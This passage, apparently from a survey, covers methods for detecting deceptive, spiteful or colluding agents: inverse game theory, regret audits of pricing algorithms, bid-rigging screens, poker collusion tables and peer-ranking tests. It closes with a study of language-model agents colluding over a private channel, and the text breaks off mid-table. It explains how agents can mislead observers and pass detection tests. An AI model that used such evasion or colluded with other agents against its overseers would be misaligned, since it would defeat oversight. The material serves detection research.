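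Choosing good tests is harder when there are many possible objectives. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives a systematic way to choose them. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the leader does not know some parameters of the follower's cost function, and chooses its moves partly to learn them. For each possible move, it calculates the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the follower's likely response depends on the unknown parameters. If every plausible follower would respond to a move in the same way, that move has a Fisher information of zero. The leader makes the most informative move, observes the response, updates its estimate and repeats.

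In 50 simulated runs of 20 rounds, this leader's estimates of three unknown parameters varied less than those of a leader who moved at random. But an informative move may be a bad one for the leader. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which minimises

(the leader's expected cost) − (a weight) × (the information gained),

and reduces the weight over time. In 300 runs of 100 rounds, this leader approached its best strategy sooner than one that never experimented. The difference disappeared later, because the second leader also learned enough from ordinary play.

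*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), by Wu, Fang and colleagues, works out how many tests the leader needs to infer the follower's objective. If the leader has *m* actions and can see the exact probabilities with which the follower responds, *m* well-chosen tests are enough, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only individual responses, halving the error in its estimates takes about four times as many tests. This is possible because the follower makes mistakes. A perfectly rational follower never chooses an inferior action, so the leader cannot learn how inferior that action is. Earlier methods that assumed perfect rationality could need exponentially more tests as the game grew.

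However, the leader recovers the follower's whole utility, including any value it places on the leader's losses. A strong preference for some action therefore does not show whether the follower wants the profit or the damage. To separate the two, the leader needs independent knowledge of the follower's profits, or tests that change the damage without changing the profit. Protecting the other party from option B is one such test. Removing Firm 2 from the market also raises Firm 1's profit, so that test works only if the observer knows how the price depends on the quantity sold.

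The followers in both studies respond to each move according to their real preferences and never try to mislead the leader. A spiteful agent that recognised the test with the harmless version of B could choose B anyway, to make the private use more believable. It would lose 1 by doing this, but it gains 3, counting its pleasure in the damage, whenever it gets to choose the harmful version instead of A. If the agent has to pass the tests to keep getting these opportunities, pretending is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than three tests for every real opportunity. The observer would do better with tests that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary choices, or with tests in which it loses more by pretending.

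### Agents that hide their goals

None of the inverse planning, inverse game theory or active testing experiments described so far involved concealed hostility. The hinderers that Ullman and colleagues studied acted openly. The simulated buyers, firms and followers all chose according to their real utilities, sometimes with random mistakes. The closest to a test on a hostile agent is the impostor experiment of do Carmo Alves and colleagues, but the observer already knew that the team had an impostor.

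Research on goal recognition has dealt with deception more directly, but usually with deception about where an agent is going rather than whether it means harm. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) studies this kind of deception. It considers recognisers that compare the shortest route to each possible goal with the shortest route to that goal through the agent's current position, and assign a higher probability to goals with a smaller detour.

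Suppose an agent starts ten steps from each of two goals, one real and one a decoy. It walks six steps to a point that is four steps from the decoy and eight from the real goal. This route is direct if the agent is heading for the decoy, but includes a four-step detour if it is heading for the real goal. Using the softmax rule with β = 1, the recogniser assigns a 98 per cent probability to the decoy being the agent's goal. The agent then walks to the real goal, so the deception has lengthened its trip from 10 steps to 14.

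A deceiver can often do this with less effort. Masters and Sardina looked for the last point on the way to the real goal at which the observer still does not think that goal the most likely. The agent needs to mislead the observer only up to this point and can then take the shortest route, since the observer will soon work out the truth anyway. If the harm happens when the agent arrives, discovering its goal late may be nearly as bad as not discovering it at all.

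*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) proposes a recogniser that becomes less confident when the agent's path is inefficient for every candidate goal. This protects the observer from being confidently wrong about an agent that wanders or deceives. Lower confidence does not reveal the agent's real goal, and honest agents may also take inefficient paths for private reasons.

Deception makes these agents less efficient because their real and apparent goals lie in different directions. A rationally adversarial agent avoids this inefficiency because a selfish agent would take the same route.

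## Testing whether self-interest alone could explain the record

Several objectives usually fit the same behaviour, so it is hard to infer which one an agent has. An observer can instead test whether any ordinary selfish objective fits the record. If none does, the agent was probably doing something other than serving its own interest. If one does, selfishness could explain the record, but the agent may still have had a different objective.

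The tests in this section define an ordinary objective differently. The most permissive allows any stable preferences, while the others assume that the agent wants profit.

### Choices that no stable preference explains

If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it presumably prefers the first. Economists call this revealed preference. Suppose a software agent buys processing time and storage on two days, with these invented prices:

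| | Price of processing | Price of storage | Units bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 processing, 2 storage | 5 | 4 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 processing, 1 storage | 5 | 4 |

On day 1 the agent could have bought the day 2 bundle and had 1 left to spend, so it must prefer the day 1 bundle. On day 2 it made the opposite choice, and no stable preference explains both choices.

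The economist Sydney Afriat turned this reasoning into a general test in 1967. For each purchase *k*, the observer looks for two numbers: *u_k*, the utility of the purchase, and *m_k*, the utility that one more unit of money would have brought at the time. The second number must be positive. For every pair of purchases *k* and *s*, the numbers must satisfy

*u_s* − *u_k* ≤ *m_k* × (cost of *s* at *k*'s prices − cost of *k* at *k*'s prices).

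In other words, *s* can be better than *k* only if it would have cost more, and the difference can't exceed what the extra money was worth. In the example, the other bundle was always cheaper by 1, so the inequalities require *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −*m*₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −*m*₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −(*m*₁ + *m*₂), which is impossible if *m*₁ and *m*₂ are both positive.

Afriat's theorem states that the inequalities have a solution exactly when some utility function that increases with every good explains all the choices. If they have no solution, the observer can rule out every such function without testing each one. A computer can check the inequalities quickly even for long records. But prices have to vary for the test to be informative, because every record passes when prices are constant.

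A violation shows that the agent was not maximising one fixed utility function. It may have sabotaged something, made a mistake, or had different work to do on the second day. Passing the test is weak evidence of innocence, because the utility function may include anything. An agent that bought storage only to deprive a rival of it would pass if it did so consistently.

#### Errors in the record

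Measurement errors can produce violations too. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes a version of the test that allows for them. The observer finds the smallest amount that makes all the inequalities solvable when added to the cost difference in each. This amount is 1 in the example. The observer then simulates the measurement errors many times to see how often they alone could produce a violation at least that large. If the observer rejects stable preferences only when this happens in no more than, say, 5 per cent of the simulations, the false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent.

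Suppose each recorded quantity in the example has a normally distributed error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, they could account for the violation about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the observer rejects the hypothesis that the agent has stable preferences. If the standard deviation is 0.25 units, the figure is about 21 per cent, so the observer does not reject it.

This procedure limits false alarms but not misses. To reduce misses, Krishnamurthy proposes adjusting the prices from one batch of observations to the next, so that an agent without stable preferences is more likely to be detected. The main application is military. A drone's manoeuvres serve as the prices and a radar's responses as the purchases, and the drone's operators want to know whether the radar is optimising something. The radar can make its objective harder to identify by deliberately responding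 slightly less well, so that its record only barely satisfies the inequalities.

#### Testing a group for coordination

Krishnamurthy also describes a test for coordination within a group. The observer knows the group's total purchases and the least each member could have received, and looks for a way to divide the totals so that each member's share satisfies Afriat's inequalities. If one exists, the record is consistent with the members having jointly maximised a weighted sum of their utilities. A target could use this test on several radars to check whether they are allocating their power jointly.

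Self-interest can explain a group's record more easily than an individual's. The purchases in the table could not have come from one agent with stable preferences, but they could have come from two, if one received everything bought on day 1 and the other received everything bought on day 2. The observer can rule out some of these divisions by learning more about what each member received.

Another version tests whether agents are playing a Nash equilibrium of a potential game, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to change its action. Krishnamurthy suggests using this test to find malicious agents in a field of sensors. These agents choose positions to avoid detection and take account of one another, while harmless agents choose positions at random. Only the malicious agents are pursuing a goal, so a record that passes the test is suspicious. The method would not work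 in a market, where honest traders pursue goals too. Krishnamurthy also notes that in more general games, every possible record may pass.

### Prices that forgo profit

A narrower test has to specify a selfish agent's objective, and for a seller the natural choice is profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses profit to audit pricing algorithms, which may learn to keep prices high together without an explicit agreement that a court could find.

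The audit measures calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most across all the rounds in which the seller used that price, with the rivals' prices unchanged. Calibrated regret is the total gain from these replacements, averaged over all rounds:

R(*c*) = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ_t [(σ(*p_t*) − *c*) × *x_t*(σ(*p_t*)) − (*p_t* − *c*) × *x_t*(*p_t*)].

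Here *T* is the number of rounds, *p_t* is the seller's price in round *t*, *x_t*(*p*) is the quantity it would have sold at price *p*, *c* is its cost per unit, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. Known algorithms can bring this regret towards zero whatever the other sellers do, so Hartline and colleagues consider it fair to require low regret of every seller. If all the sellers have low regret, their prices approach an equilibrium in which no seller would gain by replacing any of its prices.

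A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how colluders could pass that test. In their example, Seller 1 can recognise customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also Seller 2's price. No single price would have earned Seller 1 more, because Seller 1 profits from charging the two groups differently. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

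#### Unverified costs

The regulator usually does not know the seller's cost, so the seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in the range the regulator considers plausible.

Suppose a seller can charge either 6 or 10. It charges 10 and sells 3 units, but would have sold 12 at a price of 6.

| Unit cost | Profit at 10 | Profit at 6 | Regret from charging 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 24 | 6 |
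| 5 | 15 | 12 | 0 |

If the seller's unit cost is 4, it gave up 6 in profit by charging 10, which is hard to explain by self-interest. If the cost is 5, charging 10 was its best choice. The two prices earn the same profit at a cost of about 4.67, so self-interest could explain the seller's choice if its cost could plausibly be higher than that. If a regulator could establish that the cost was at most 4.5, it could conclude that the seller's regret was at least 1.5.

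A seller can benefit from this without lying about its cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two sellers with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2, whose algorithms used those costs to learn prices by trial and error. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the algorithms mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 if its cost was assumed to be 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was plausible. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, which requires evidence from outside the pricing record.

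#### Data requirements

The auditor also needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. In the 2024 method, the algorithm chooses each price at random with recorded probabilities, giving every possible price some chance in every round. When the seller charges a price, the auditor divides the quantity sold by the probability of that price. If a seller has a 1 in 50 chance of charging 6, does so in one round out of 50, and sells 12 units, the auditor counts 600 units for that round and none for the other 49. The average is the correct 12 per round, but the estimate is very noisy.

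Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit works if the number of rounds is at least

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × *p_max*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *p_max* is the highest price, *r* is the target regret, π is the smallest probability the algorithm gives any price, and α is the permitted chance of error. A seller whose true regret is at most *r* then passes with probability at least 1 − α. One whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails with the same probability.

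The formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds for ten possible prices, a smallest probability of 1 per cent, a target regret of 5 per cent of the highest price and a 5 per cent chance of error. Doubling the smallest probability reduces this to about 1.7 billion, but makes the seller charge unsuitable prices more often. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and estimates may be useful much sooner. The 2025 paper still recommends the method mainly for online markets with very frequent transactions. A competitive seller will fail the test if it provides too little data.

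The 2025 refinement no longer requires sellers to try every price. It assumes that demand never rises with price, so the highest demand consistent with the data at an unused price is the estimated demand at the nearest lower price the seller did use. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The regret calculated from these demand figures is called pessimistic regret.

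In the earlier example, suppose there are 20 customers and the seller has never charged 6. The auditor assumes the seller could have sold 20 units at that price. Even at a cost of 5, the seller would have earned 20 instead of 15, so its pessimistic regret is 5. The seller can clear itself by occasionally charging 6 and showing that only 12 customers buy. Hartline and colleagues prove that their method is at least as lenient as any other that reliably fails sellers with persistent regret. The formula for the number of rounds is the same, except that π now covers only the prices the seller uses.

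#### Profit now and profit later

Calibrated regret counts only the profit a seller could have made if its rivals had not reacted. A seller may keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war. That can be in its long-term self-interest, but the seller will still fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they regard high prices sustained by the threat of retaliation as collusion.

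*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) proposes a test that takes rivals' reactions into account. The test retrains one pricing algorithm while its rivals keep their existing strategies. In simulations, the retrained algorithm found a more profitable strategy if the algorithms had been colluding, but not if they had been competing. The punishments the colluding algorithms had learned were apparently too weak to deter an algorithm retrained against them. Retraining an algorithm in a live market would require control over all the others, so Courthoud also developed a version that uses only one algorithm's own recent data.

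### Winning bids with no close rivals

Public works auctions provide evidence from real firms. In a sealed-bid procurement auction, each firm secretly submits a price for the job. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount it bid. The reserve price is the most the buyer will pay.

In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) studied 7,111 auctions held by Japanese municipalities and 78,272 held by the national government. For each bid, they subtracted the lowest rival bid and divided the result by the reserve price. A negative result means the firm won, and a result near zero means it narrowly won or lost. Results very near zero were surprisingly rare in both sets of auctions.

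This is suspicious because a winner with no close rivals could have bid more. Suppose a firm wins 30 per cent of the time by bidding 95, and each job costs it 80. Bidding 96 would raise its profit on each win from 15 to 16, so 95 is the better bid only if bidding 96 would reduce the firm's chance of winning to about 28.1 per cent or less. If rivals hardly ever bid between 95 and 96, the chance barely changes, and the firm is giving up profit by bidding 95.

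High costs could not explain this result. Even if the job cost the firm nothing, its chance of winning would have to fall to about 29.7 per cent, and higher costs would require a larger fall. Chassang and colleagues can therefore test for competition without knowing any firm's costs, and their test also allows for almost any differences in what the firms know. They assume that winning a contract does not change a firm's later costs, which may be wrong for a firm close to capacity.

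Chassang and colleagues also found that cutting a bid by 2 per cent would have multiplied the average chance of winning by about 4.5 in the municipal auctions and 4.1 in the national ones. The cut would have been profitable unless the firm's profit margin was below about 3 per cent of its bid. A firm could therefore defend itself against this second test by arguing that its costs were high.

Other evidence links the missing close bids to collusion. In the national auctions, the gap was much clearer among bids above 90 per cent of the reserve price than among those below 80 per cent, as one would expect if cartels were raising prices. Japan's competition authority also accused firms supplying traffic signs, bridges, concrete and floodgates of rigging bids. After the investigations began, the gap disappeared in every group except the concrete suppliers, who had at first denied the charges and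 seem to have continued colluding for some time. However, Chassang and colleagues caution that a firm can fail their tests without having colluded.

### Who wins close contests

Cartels often take turns winning contracts or let the firm that already holds a contract keep it, but competition can produce the same patterns. An incumbent may have lower costs, and a firm with a lot of unfinished work may bid high. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two explanations by looking only at auctions decided by very small margins.

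Their test relies on a simple argument, set out in an earlier draft, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019), *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*. Let D(*b*) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of *b*. It wins narrowly if the best rival bid is between *b* and *b* + ε, and loses narrowly if that bid is between *b* − ε and *b*. Its chance of winning a close contest is therefore

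[D(*b*) − D(*b* + ε)] / [D(*b* − ε) − D(*b* + ε)].

If D changes smoothly, the best rival bid is about equally likely to be just above or just below *b*. As ε shrinks, the numerator approaches half the denominator, so the chance of winning approaches one-half. This holds for incumbents and newcomers, and for busy and idle firms. Among competitive firms, narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore have similar characteristics, even if those characteristics affect their costs.

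The argument can fail if D has a sudden jump. Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer know each other's costs, and bidding is free. The incumbent can bid exactly the newcomer's cost and win, while the newcomer bids the same or slightly more and loses. The incumbent then wins every close contest without collusion. Kawai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that bidding costs something, because a newcomer with no chance of winning would not bid.

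The 2022 paper applied the test to school milk auctions in Ohio, where dairies had admitted agreeing not to undercut one another's existing contracts. In auctions where all the bidders were implicated, narrow winners were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents. In auctions where none were implicated, the difference was not significant, even though that sample was more than ten times larger.

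The 2019 draft applied the test to about 18,000 auctions in 22 Japanese municipalities. Firms that narrowly won and firms that narrowly lost differed significantly in incumbency and unfinished work when the winning bid was high relative to the reserve price, but not when it was low. The draft also grouped firms that often bid in the same auctions. Of the 30 most active groups, six failed the test at the 5 per cent level. If all 30 had been competing, only one or two would be expected to fail, and the chance of six or more failures would be about 0.3 per cent if the tests were independent.

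Passing the test does not rule out collusion, because a cartel could stage its close contests so that the winners look random. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) told firms about a similar test, and some of those firms seem to have changed their bids while continuing to collude.

### Why a rational adversary passes

The profit tests detect agents that give up profit. Colluders give up profit when they pass up a chance to undercut one another, and costly saboteurs give it up to cause harm, but honest agents also give it up when they are incompetent. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller whose algorithm optimises badly will fail their audit even if it is not colluding.

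A rationally adversarial agent passes the test because it gives up nothing. The seller who can charge 6 or 10 can be such an agent. If its verified cost is 4.7 and demand falls evenly as the price rises from 6 to 10, charging 10 instead of 6 raises its profit from 15.6 to 15.9, while its customers lose 30. This greatly reduces social welfare, but the seller's regret is zero. If its cost were 4.6, charging 10 would harm the customers just as much, but the seller would have a regret of 0.6 and might fail.

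An indifferent seller and a malicious one with a cost of 4.7 would both charge 10, so a test based on regret flags them equally often. It will even rate an honest seller that makes mistakes as more suspicious than a malicious one that makes none.

Verifying costs does help detect spiteful agents that sacrifice profit. In the earlier example of two competing firms, the spiteful firm behaved like a selfish firm with a lower cost, so an observer who knew its true cost could rule out self-interest alone. The overcharging seller, by contrast, could pass as selfish only if its cost seemed high.

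Tests of self-interest can also limit the damage from adversaries they cannot identify. In the earlier choice among x, y and z, a regret threshold of 1 might deter a saboteur from choosing z, which has a regret of 4.5. The saboteur could still choose y, which has no regret and does a little over half as much damage as z. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest mistakes, but it would also let the saboteur give up more of its payoff to do harm.

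## Measuring whom an agent's actions help and harm

Regret tests do not measure the harm an agent does to others. To detect that harm, an observer has to estimate how each action changed the other agents' prospects, then look for effects that would not be expected from a self-interested agent.

Researchers have mostly used this approach to find collusion. In poker, for example, a player may raise whenever a partner raises, regardless of their own cards. Each raise is legal, but together the raises force a third player to fold or pay more. A selfish player would have no reason to favour one opponent over another in this way.

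### The collusion table

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) records such effects in a collusion table. It uses a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in the game. If the function gives Player A −2, B +3 and C −1 before A raises, and A −3, B +7 and C −4 afterwards, then the raise has reduced A's expected winnings by 1, increased B's by 4 and reduced C's by 3.

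The table adds up these changes over a hand. The effect of player *k* on player *j* is

C(*j*, *k*) = Σ [V_j(after the action) − V_j(before the action)],

where the sum covers every action that *k* took and V_j is the value function for *j*. Mazrooei and colleagues give this example, with an extra column for the effect of the cards:

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
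|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published table has +2 for C's effect on A, but only +1 makes the totals add up and produces the published scores.)

C won 30 in this hand because of good cards, which were worth 45, while A and B lost. Through their actions, A and B cost C 12 and helped each other. Someone who looked only at the money would not suspect them of ganging up on C.

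Mazrooei and colleagues calculate two scores for each pair of players. The total impact score is the sum of each player's effects on itself and on the other. For A and B, this is −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = +12.

The marginal impact score measures favouritism between two players. It takes each player's effect on their partner, subtracts their average effect on everyone outside the pair, and adds the two results. A helped B by 8 and harmed C by 5, a difference of 13. B helped A by 13 and harmed C by 7, a difference of 20. The pair's score is therefore +33.

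The other pairs have negative scores: −10 and −14 for A and C, and −14 and −19 for B and C. Neither score requires a list of known collusive tricks, because both measure the results of the players' actions.

### The poker experiment

Mazrooei and colleagues had no records of human games with known colluders, so they created their own players. They used a simplified form of Texas Hold'em with three players and two rounds of betting. A learning program produced the strategies by playing against itself many times. To produce colluders, the researchers had it maximise

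own winnings + 0.9 × partner's winnings.

The three players' winnings always add up to zero, so this is the same as maximising 0.1 × own winnings − 0.9 × the third player's winnings. Loyalty to the partner is therefore equivalent to extreme hostility to the third player, with a spite weight of −9.

There were seven types of player, each in a strong and a weak version:

- two colluders, who cooperated when they met and otherwise played normally;
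- a normal player;
- a defender, who played a special defence only when facing both colluders;
- a paranoid player, who always used that defence;
- two accidental colluders, one of whom always played as if the player on its right were its partner, and the other as if the player on its left were.

The accidental colluders represented poor players who help others by mistake. Every trio of the 14 players played a million hands. The researchers then ranked all 91 pairs using two value functions. Each function estimated what the players would win if everyone followed a particular normal strategy for the rest of the hand. Version A used the strong normal player's strategy, and version B used a cruder one.

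The table shows the scores in thousandths of a big blind (a standard compulsory bet) per hand, with each pair's rank in brackets.

| Pair | Total impact, A | Total impact, B | Marginal impact, A | Marginal impact, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 (1) | 89.0 (1) | 109.2 (2) | 110.7 (2) |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 (2) | 30.6 (4) | 45.4 (3) | 41.7 (3) |
| Strong and weak accidental colluders, both favouring the right | 37.5 (3) | 34.8 (3) | 119.6 (1) | 123.8 (1) |
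| Strong accidental colluders, one favouring each side | 34.9 (4) | 36.6 (2) | 22.0 (4) | 35.3 (4) |
| Next highest pair | 9.2 (5) | 13.3 (5) | 5.4 (5) | 14.0 (5) |

Both pairs of deliberate colluders ranked in the top four every time. Detecting the weak colluders is more impressive, because they lost money overall. *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012), a fuller account of the same research, also ranks the pairs by what they won when playing together. By that measure, the weak colluders came only eleventh, behind nine pairs of strong players who were not colluding with each other.

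The scores did not separate deliberate from accidental collusion. An accidental pair looked more suspicious than either deliberate pair when measured by marginal impact. The weak colluders and the two accidental pairs had similar total impact scores, with differences well within the margin of error of about 15. The accidental colluders had no agreement or partner, but their actions had much the same effects as collusion. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore present the ranking as a guide to whom human investigators should examine first, not as proof of guilt.

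The method also needs a lot of data. When Mazrooei and colleagues cut each match to 100,000 hands, the strong colluders ranked first on both scores and the weak ones ranked third or fourth. They point out that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. But every pair appeared in 12 different trios, so even the reduced test used 1.2 million hands per pair. Two professionals playing 400,000 hands a year would need three years to play that many together, even if they always played at the same table.

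Real games have far more players to compare. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, 2022) applied an outlier-detection algorithm to two sets of real match records. Each set had more than 170,000 players, who could form over 14 billion pairs.

#### Errors in the value function

The results depend heavily on the value function. Mazrooei also tried a very simple one that assumes everyone will call (match the current bet) for the rest of the hand. With this function, in a match between the two strong colluders and a normal player, the total impact score was 401 for the colluders but 456 for one colluder paired with the normal player.

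The simple value function failed in a test with three honest players who all used the same strategy. It made each player appear to help itself by 332 to 572 and to harm each opponent by 89 to 359. In a similar match, a value function based on a good strategy gave no effect larger than about 1.5. Real players often fold or raise, and the table showed a large effect whenever their actions differed from those assumed in the simple value function. An honest player with an unusual style could therefore appear to be doing great harm.

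The table can also miss unskilled colluders. Mazrooei created an even weaker pair, who could tell only whether their cards were good or bad. They lost money by trying to collude, and none of the five scores Mazrooei tried detected them.

### Finding a lone adversary

The observer could in principle use the same table to detect a single agent that harms others for little or no gain. That agent's column would show large losses to others and a small gain, or a loss, to the agent itself.

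Poker is poorly suited to distinguishing an agent that only wants to harm a player from one that is colluding. Its winnings always add up to zero, so every column does too, and whatever an agent takes from one player must go to itself or to another player. In the example, A's actions made A lose 3 and C lose 5, and B gained all 8. An agent that harms a player without gaining from it will therefore always seem to be helping someone else, as a colluder would.

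In a game where the total can change, the sum of a column estimates the agent's effect on social welfare, and the choice of value function becomes critical. In the earlier example, option x gave the agent 10 and the others 40, y gave 10.5 and 20, and z gave 6 and 10. The table shows the effects the value function would record if it assumes that the agent will choose x, and if it assumes that the agent will choose y.

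| Agent's actual choice | Effect on agent, x assumed | Effect on others, x assumed | Effect on agent, y assumed | Effect on others, y assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y (rationally adversarial) | +0.5 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| z (irrationally adversarial) | −4 | −30 | −4.5 | −10 |

A value function calculated for selfish play already accounts for the agent choosing y, so that choice registers as harmless. To detect a rational adversary, the observer has to compare the adversary's choice with the less harmful alternative, x. This comparison would also reveal harm done by an ordinary selfish agent, such as one that chose w, so the observer would still have to check how much the agent gained.

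An observer could make the comparison directly by using the value function to estimate the result of every action available to the agent. This would turn the definition of an adversarial action into a test, although errors in the estimates could easily hide a gain as small as 0.5 or create a false one. Mazrooei and colleagues scored only pairs of agents, and no published experiment seems to use the table to find a lone adversary.

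### Dependence between players' actions

Another way to look for collusion does not need a value function. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, measure the mutual information between two players' actions, which is how much knowing one player's action helps to predict the other's. It is

I = Σ p(*a*, *b*) ln[p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))],

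where p(*a*, *b*) is how often the first player chooses *a* while the second chooses *b*, and p(*a*) and p(*b*) are how often each player chooses those actions overall. If the players act independently, I is zero.

Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors each choose each move a third of the time. If they secretly agree to make the same move in half of the rounds and choose independently in the rest, they will match in two-thirds of rounds instead of one-third. Each player's own record still looks random, but the mutual information between their moves is 0.23 nats.

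This figure is also the divergence per round between the pair's joint behaviour and independent play. By the earlier rule, an observer who knew what pattern to look for could detect it at a 1 per cent false alarm rate in about 20 rounds (4.61/0.23).

Bonjour and colleagues report that mutual information revealed different degrees of collusion in repeated rock, paper, scissors, and they extended the method to poker. Collusion is harder to detect in poker because players act in turn and respond to one another. Two honest players may both fold after a third raises, which makes their actions dependent without any agreement. The same can happen when traders react to the same news. An observer would need to control for everything both agents could see before checking whether their actions were still dependent.

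Mutual information also shows only that two agents' actions are connected, not whether the connection harms anyone, and it cannot detect an adversary that works alone.

### Rankings that depend on the reviewer's own stake

A third approach is to test whether an agent treats others differently depending on what it stands to gain. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) applies this to peer assessment, where students rank one another's work and the combined rankings decide their grades. A student may be able to get a better grade by ranking strong rivals low.

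If students gave scores instead of rankings, a selfish student could give everyone the lowest score, and an observer could detect this from the unusual number of low scores. A ranking always has one first place, one second place and so on, so the observer cannot use this clue. But the best way to manipulate a ranking depends on the quality of the student's own work, so a selfish student's ranking should depend on that quality, while an honest student's should not.

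The test has three steps:

1. For each reviewer, compare the final position of their own work with its average position if they had ranked the others at random. Add up the differences. Because first place is position 1, a negative total means that reviewers' rankings helped their own work.
2. Shuffle the record of who wrote what, without assigning anyone a work they reviewed, and calculate the total again. Do this many times.
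3. Report manipulation if the real total is lower than almost all of the shuffled ones.

With 100 shuffles and a permitted false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test reports manipulation only if at most five shuffled totals are as low as the real one.

Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate cannot exceed the permitted level, whatever rule combines the rankings. The proof assumes that the organisers assign reviews at random and that honest reviewers' errors are unrelated to their own work. An honest reviewer would then have given the same ranking if they had written a different work, so the real total is equally likely to fall anywhere among the shuffled totals. The second assumption may be wrong, because good students may also be better judges. In simulations where good students were better judges, the false alarm rate still stayed within the limit.

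#### How often the test detected manipulation

To see how people manipulate rankings, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a game with 55 students from an artificial intelligence course. Each game had 20 players, and each player's imaginary work had a different value from 1 to 20. Players saw the values of four others' work and ranked them. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. The students played against truthful computer programs in the first four rounds and against one another in the fifth.

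In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which on average gains nothing. By the fourth round, 96 per cent were putting their closest rivals last and the most distant first. For example, a student whose own value was 10 would rank works worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12.

Stelmakh and colleagues then applied the test to 1,000 random groups of 20 students in each round. They ran it with and without impartial rankings, such as an instructor might provide. With impartial rankings, the test evaluates each student's ranking as if everyone else had ranked honestly.

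| Round | Other players | Detection rate with impartial rankings | Detection rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truthful programs | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Truthful programs | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Truthful programs | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Truthful programs | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 9% | 8% |

Without impartial rankings, the test often did no better than chance (5 per cent). It is designed to detect successful manipulation, and the students' strategies worked against honest players but not necessarily against 19 other manipulators. When almost everyone cheats, the observer also has little honest behaviour to compare against.

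The low rate in the fifth round seems to be bad luck. It depended on which students reviewed which works. In simulations with 1,000 different assignments, the test with impartial rankings performed well above chance in every round.

The test gives one result for the whole group, so it does not identify individuals. It also detects selfishness rather than hostility. A reviewer who always ranks a personal enemy last, whatever the quality of the reviewer's own work, is not responding to their own stake, so the test would not detect this behaviour.

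In a market, the observer would have to reverse this idea, because traders are expected to respond to their own stakes. An agent is suspicious if it keeps harming a rival when it no longer has anything to gain. The earlier trial in which a spiteful firm's rival stopped selling for a day was based on similar reasoning.

### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents leave a record of what they say and do, so an observer can check whether the two agree. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) checked this in *COLOSSEUM* with teams in three simulated workplaces. In one, agents divided up software tasks; in another, they scheduled hospital patients and moved supplies between hospitals; in the third, they arranged meetings. The agents discussed their plans, and then each chose its actions.

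Every task has a formula for the team's total reward and for each agent's share of the credit, which makes three measurements possible:

- Overall regret is how far the team fell short of its best possible reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- An agent's own regret is regret in the usual sense, measured in credit.
- Coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the average regret of the suspected colluders.

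If two suspected colluders could each have gained 1 more and the other agents could each have gained 4 more, the coalition advantage is 3. Separately, the language model GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Three people also rated 36 transcripts, and the model agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did.

#### When talk and action disagree

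In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models, first without suggesting that the two agents should collude and then with an instruction to maximise their joint reward.

| | No instruction to collude | Instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
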